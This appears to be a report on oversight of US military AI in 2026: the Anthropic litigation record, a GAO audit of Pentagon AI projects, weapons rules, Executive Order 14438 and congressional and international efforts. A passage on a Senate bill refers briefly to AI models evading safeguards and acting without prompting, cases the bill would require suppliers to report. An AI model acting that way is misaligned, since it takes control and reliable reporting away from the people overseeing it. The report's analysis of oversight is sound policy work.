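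The public knows most of this, including the emails, the account of the 24 February meeting and Michael's memorandum, only because Anthropic sued. The government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket, so secrecy can't have been the reason for withholding it from Anthropic beforehand. The congressional committees had received Hegseth's letters, which lacked the required explanation, and Lin noted in the order that Congress did not ask for more. The court papers do not identify the operation that the executive asked about or show what soldiers used Claude for.

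This is a single, unusual case. Anthropic had plenty of money, other customers and a public mission it was unwilling to abandon. Lawsuits also reveal only negotiations that fail. Several other companies reached agreements with the Pentagon, and outsiders don't know whether they quietly won concessions or gave in to similar threats.

The lessons of this case may not apply to other products or in other countries. Microsoft could switch off storage for an Israeli intelligence unit because the recordings were in its own data centres, while Anthropic had handed its model over and could not take it back. A supplier's power therefore depends partly on who runs the machines. Other countries' courts would apply different law, and some would give a company no hearing. Even in the United States, the outcome depended on the wording of two statutes that Congress can amend and on a 2–1 decision that the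 full D.C. Circuit may still overturn.

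## Audits and legislative records: what the overseers can see

Unlike courts, auditors can examine projects that have caused no dispute. In October 2026, the US Congress's auditors published a rare account of how the Pentagon builds its AI systems.

### The GAO's ten projects

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A May 2021 memorandum turned them into six "tenets" of responsible AI, which call for department-wide oversight, testing and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how much of this the Pentagon had done.

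The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that they come from a memo, which has less force than a department instruction.

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten included all the main armed services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included target-recognition software and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

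| What the GAO asked about | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the responsible-AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| A body to oversee the work | 9 had set one up or begun to |
| Oversight activities, such as reviews | 7 had taken steps towards them |

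In the first row, the four teams that had found no risks may be more worrying than the six that had, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. Czyz also said that some projects were at an early stage, which could explain missing requirements and uncertainty about monitoring. But planning for monitoring early costs less than adding it to a finished weapon.

The ten answers can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Officials told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that they were building military AI without a single requirement that matched the tenets, and they had no obvious motive to make that up. The reassuring answers deserve more caution, because the officials were describing their own work. Even if the GAO had drawn the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using the usual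 95% range. That is about 25 to almost 250 of the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. The sample was not random, and the GAO warned against generalising from it.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in a plan the Pentagon wrote four years earlier were still incomplete in April. The council through which the services share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the Pentagon said it could have helped with problems they had during that time.

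The division also has two jobs that can conflict. Its officials told the GAO that it was supposed to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, and to speed up adoption by streamlining "policy/regulatory barriers". Since August 2025 its parent office has reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defense. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

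One survey answer suggests that commercial secrecy can add to official secrecy. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the survey, reports that an Air Force official wrote that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Air Force is the customer, and its staff have security clearances. If they can't see inside the product, an outside inspector who relies on them won't either. This is one answer about one project, so it shows only that the problem occurs. A Marine Corps answer described a different obstacle: the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

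The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. It had also partly accepted an earlier GAO recommendation to define its AI workforce, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. A year after that promise, it had sent GAO no further information. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that Pentagon policy did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as what to demand on data rights and testing. Without those lessons, staff will probably be unprepared to negotiate with suppliers.

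Audits are also slow. The GAO began this one in September 2024 at the request of a Senate committee and published it 25 months later. In that time, the Pentagon signed its first agreements with four makers of frontier models, broke with one of them, used AI in a war and signed eight companies for classified networks. Most of the answers date from before January 2026, when Hegseth told the Pentagon to speed up in his "AI-first" strategy. Outsiders can't fill the gap by counting projects themselves, because the Pentagon is exempt from the inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies must submit, as the GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

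### Rules on weapons, tests and costs

Officials have to obey the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander could satisfy it by sending a properly tested autonomous weapon into a limited area for a limited time.

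The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exempt weapons include those that defend a base or ship against a sudden mass attack under human supervision, and those that only attack targets a person has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or software that is not itself a weapon, so it largely excludes targeting systems like Maven, which probably influence far more strikes than autonomous weapons do.

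The version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in force at the start of 2026 dated from January 2023, and OpenAI's agreement for classified networks cited it. In his strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the new priorities. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote, but Congress requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. Another law requires the Pentagon to report to those committees every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Those reports could provide information that field reporting can't, if the committees read them and publish what they safely can.

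International law adds a separate check. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at military targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They rely on test results and on how the military expects to use the weapon.

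This procedure is harder to apply to AI because an update can change how a weapon behaves after the lawyers have approved it. Governments also seldom publish their reviews. Malik, Nayak and colleagues note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) that no state has publicly disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Some states may have carried one out in secret, but a legislature that knows neither the result nor the date of a review can't tell whether an update has made it obsolete.

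Testing has a stronger basis in American law. In 1983 Congress created an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether major weapons work under realistic conditions and to report to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous staff, arguing that it duplicated other work and that the cut would save $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible because each service has its own testers, but those testers belong to the service that wants the weapon. Seven months later the GAO made 13 recommendations after finding that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a product develops (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). Those practices matter most for software that changes every few weeks.

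Cost rules have also loosened. A 1962 law requires companies that negotiate large contracts without competition to certify that their cost data is accurate, and the government can recover the money if it was not. The defence policy law for fiscal 2026 raised the threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million. Supporters say this spares small suppliers a lot of paperwork. But a company selling the Navy a $9 million batch of sensors that nobody else makes no longer has to certify what they cost. The change matters less for AI models and cloud services, because the law already exempted most commercial products.

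### Executive Order 14438

When a department won't cooperate, Congress can question its suppliers, who have their own records and emails. On 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, President Trump signed an order that makes this much harder, titled "Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting".

1. Someone in Congress asks a federal contractor or subcontractor about its government work or its communications with officials.
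2. The company must immediately tell the White House and the agency that hired it. This includes requests that it had already received when Trump signed the order.
3. The White House or the agency decides whether executive privilege protects any of the communications. Executive privilege is the president's qualified right to keep internal deliberations confidential.
4. If they decide that it does, they can instruct the company to withhold those communications, and the company must comply.
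5. If the company disobeys, the agency must consider ending its contracts or barring it from future ones.

Penalties are not automatic (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*), but a company that depends on government work would take the possibility seriously. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, and main contractors are responsible for their subcontractors.

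National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* notes that the order does not define a "request" or limit it to subpoenas, so a phone call from one member's office might count. The order also has no procedure for settling disagreements about privilege. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) adds that the order sets no deadline for the White House's review and does not protect companies that obey it from contempt charges.

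If a committee asked Palantir whether its software had proposed as a target the Iranian school that an American airstrike hit on the first day of the war, the company would have to alert the White House immediately, before answering. An email in which an officer discussed the strike with a Palantir engineer might be privileged, classified or both. The software's general error rate, from the company's own tests, should not be privileged, since the order covers communications and not all business records. In practice, a cautious company might withhold both the email and the error rate until someone told it what to do, which could take months because there is no deadline.

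The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as protection against "congressional overreach" and accuses some congressional leaders of harassing private companies. The order, quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), asserts that Congress can seek information only for a valid legislative purpose that leaves core executive functions alone. This argument has some merit. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege because advisers speak more frankly in confidence, and the privilege would mean little if Congress could get officials' emails with contractors from the contractors themselves.

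Critics object to who makes the decisions under the order. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called it "blatantly unlawful" and said that contractors had a duty and a right to speak truthfully to Congress, according to National Law Review (2026). Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, described suppliers as having to choose between an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow. Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, warned of the same dilemma.

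Suspension is a stronger immediate threat to a contractor than prosecution for contempt of Congress. An agency can suspend a contractor within days. Contempt is a crime, but the Justice Department, which the president controls, decides whether to prosecute. A company could reasonably expect no charges before January 2029, though a later administration could still bring them within the five-year time limit. Committees can also sue to enforce a subpoena. For most companies, the safest course in the short run is probably to obey the White House, so the order is effective even if a court would eventually strike it down.

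A court might reject the order on either of two grounds. First, the order relies partly on the Procurement Act, a 1949 law that lets presidents set policy for economical and efficient purchasing. Federal appeals courts blocked President Biden from using the same law to require vaccination for contractors' staff because they found the link to purchasing too weak. Controlling what contractors tell Congress seems even less related to economical purchasing, though the order's title may include the word "efficiencies" to suggest a connection. Second, privilege is a qualified claim, which courts weigh against the need for the information. A company that must obey an instruction to withhold information does so before any judge has weighed the claim.

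The closest precedent also concerned a technology company and surveillance. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington twice declined to rule for either side and sent the two branches back to negotiate. If judges do the same now, the outcome will depend on which side can wait longer. That is usually the White House, since a committee's term lasts two years.

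### What Congress is doing

The Democrats who want to investigate are in the minority until January, so they can only make requests. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to members of Trump's family and senior officials in November, telling them to preserve documents. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, replied that Democrats could not yet compel anything and warned that some of their expected tactics could amount to "blatant criminality". Scharf also told federal agencies to get White House approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

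Company donations are one of the main subjects of lawmakers' inquiries. Trump is building a White House ballroom with private money, and the donors that the White House named in October 2025 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, all of them Pentagon suppliers. Lawmakers have asked about the donations and plan to pursue them in 2027. Justice Department officials responded with their own demands that records be preserved, and threatened legal consequences. A donation alone does not show that a company got anything in return, since these firms would have won large contracts anyway. Investigators would need the dates of the gifts and of the contract decisions, and any messages between a company and the White House that mention both. Executive Order 14438 covers those messages.

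Democrats take over the committees on 3 January 2027, which will give them subpoena power. Government contracts are among their top priorities, especially Pentagon money that goes to companies with ties to Trump's family. Working through the GAO may also let them avoid part of the fight over the order. The law requires most prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to include a clause that lets the GAO examine the company's records, although some newcomers are exempt and officials can waive the clause. A committee could therefore ask the GAO to inspect a model maker's records on test results or misuse. The White House might argue that a GAO inquiry is also a "congressional request", but the GAO's access, unlike a committee's letter, would rest on a term that the company and the Pentagon had both signed.

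Oversight of military AI has some bipartisan support. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies seemed to be putting rapid adoption ahead of governance. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the following month. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

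Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They would also have to report past evasions of safeguards and cases in which a model acted without prompting. They would have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate, and report serious incidents such as theft within 72 hours and material faults within seven days.

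This would help inspectors considerably, because it would create dated records that the Pentagon could not easily deny having. A threshold based on contract ceilings would cover all four of the original model makers, but one based on money committed could leave most of them out for years, since the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement by March 2026.

Under the bill, whose full name is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, companies would report their own failures to the Pentagon. Banks described it as a way to stop insiders and protect America's lead in AI. It does not cover misuse by the Pentagon itself, which would need a different law. Neither the "any lawful use" clauses in the Pentagon's contracts nor this year's court rulings provide such rules. Reed has called for them, but the parties have not agreed on any.

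Malik and colleagues borrow a distinction from political science between two kinds of congressional oversight. "Police patrols" are regular inspections, which take a lot of time and seldom win votes. "Fire alarms" are complaints from the press, companies or citizens, which Congress can wait for with little effort, so legislators rationally prefer them. The GAO's survey was a patrol, and it took two years to cover ten projects. Most of what the public learned about military AI in 2026 came from alarms, and Executive Order 14438 lets the White House learn of each complaint that involves a contractor and sometimes suppress it.

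### Overseers in other democracies

Malik and colleagues compared the legislative committees that oversee secret work in six democracies. They wanted to know which committees could lawfully receive a report, within 72 hours of authorisation, on an autonomous cyber weapon that a government was about to use. They checked whether each committee has a legal right to secret information, can compel answers and may lawfully examine particular operations.

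| Country | Access to secrets | What stands in the way of examining a current operation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
| Australia | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | Yes | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
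| Germany | The government must inform the panel but can sometimes refuse | The panel oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | No legal right | The defence committee depends on what the ministry volunteers |
| United States | Yes | Committees hear of covert action promptly, but of military cyber operations only in quarterly briefings |

At most one of the six bodies, the American intelligence committees, could receive such a report today. Malik and colleagues found that five of the six have a legal route to secrets, but that the laws granting access often also exclude current operations. Governments seem to have agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress.

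Even in the United States, which is an exception, legislative oversight of cyber operations is partial. Cyber operations that the CIA runs as covert action are reported to the intelligence committees, while those that Cyber Command runs as military activities are reported to the defence committees in a quarterly briefing. But the Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations to kill or capture a person. Congress can therefore scrutinise a raid on one individual sooner than the use of an autonomous cyber weapon that could damage a foreign power grid.

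Malik and colleagues would copy the system in Canada, which was not among the six. Its committee can review any national security activity unless the operation is still running and a minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start, so that it exists outside the executive before anyone can lose or rewrite it. A government might avoid this duty by never recording that its system was autonomous, so they want the authorisation itself to trigger it.

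The legal finding is well supported because it comes from the texts of the laws, although specialists in German or French law might read some provisions differently. As a check, three instances of a language model separately classified the same bodies, and all three also rated only the United States a clear "yes". This is a weak test, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The claim that no legislature has ever reviewed an autonomous cyber weapon before its use is much harder to establish, because it rests on three known cases and a closed briefing may leave no public trace.

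The study also covers only one kind of oversight. Germany's parliament has weak oversight of intelligence operations but strong oversight of military purchases, because its budget committee must approve contracts above €25 million. In February 2026 the committee approved attack drones from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, after members questioned Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. No American committee votes on individual contracts the way Germany's does. The German rule slows purchases, and a committee that approves hundreds of contracts can't study each one carefully, but the rule lets legislators ask who owns a supplier before the money is spent. China has nothing comparable to any of these bodies, according to Malik and colleagues.

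### International talks

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons. In 2023 they gave an expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Many governments favour banning weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limiting the rest, for example by restricting the area and duration of an attack.

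The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough, and the United States prefers voluntary commitments. The United States supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, which passed by 166 votes to 3, but joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution in November 2025. More than 120 states want a binding treaty, but few of the countries that make the most advanced weapons do.

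Voluntary agreements have had similar problems. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on its responsible use, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate without the holdouts, as they did over anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it made landmines harder to sell and justify, and for years even some countries outside it used fewer of them. Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than landmines, which are easy to recognise. An inspector may have to read a drone's software to tell whether it chose its own target, and an operator can change that software overnight. After the Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian experts could read the drone's software only because nobody had encrypted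 the computer in the wreckage.

A treaty on weapons would also leave out targeting software like Maven and programs that search intercepted calls, and the companies that run them are not parties to the talks.
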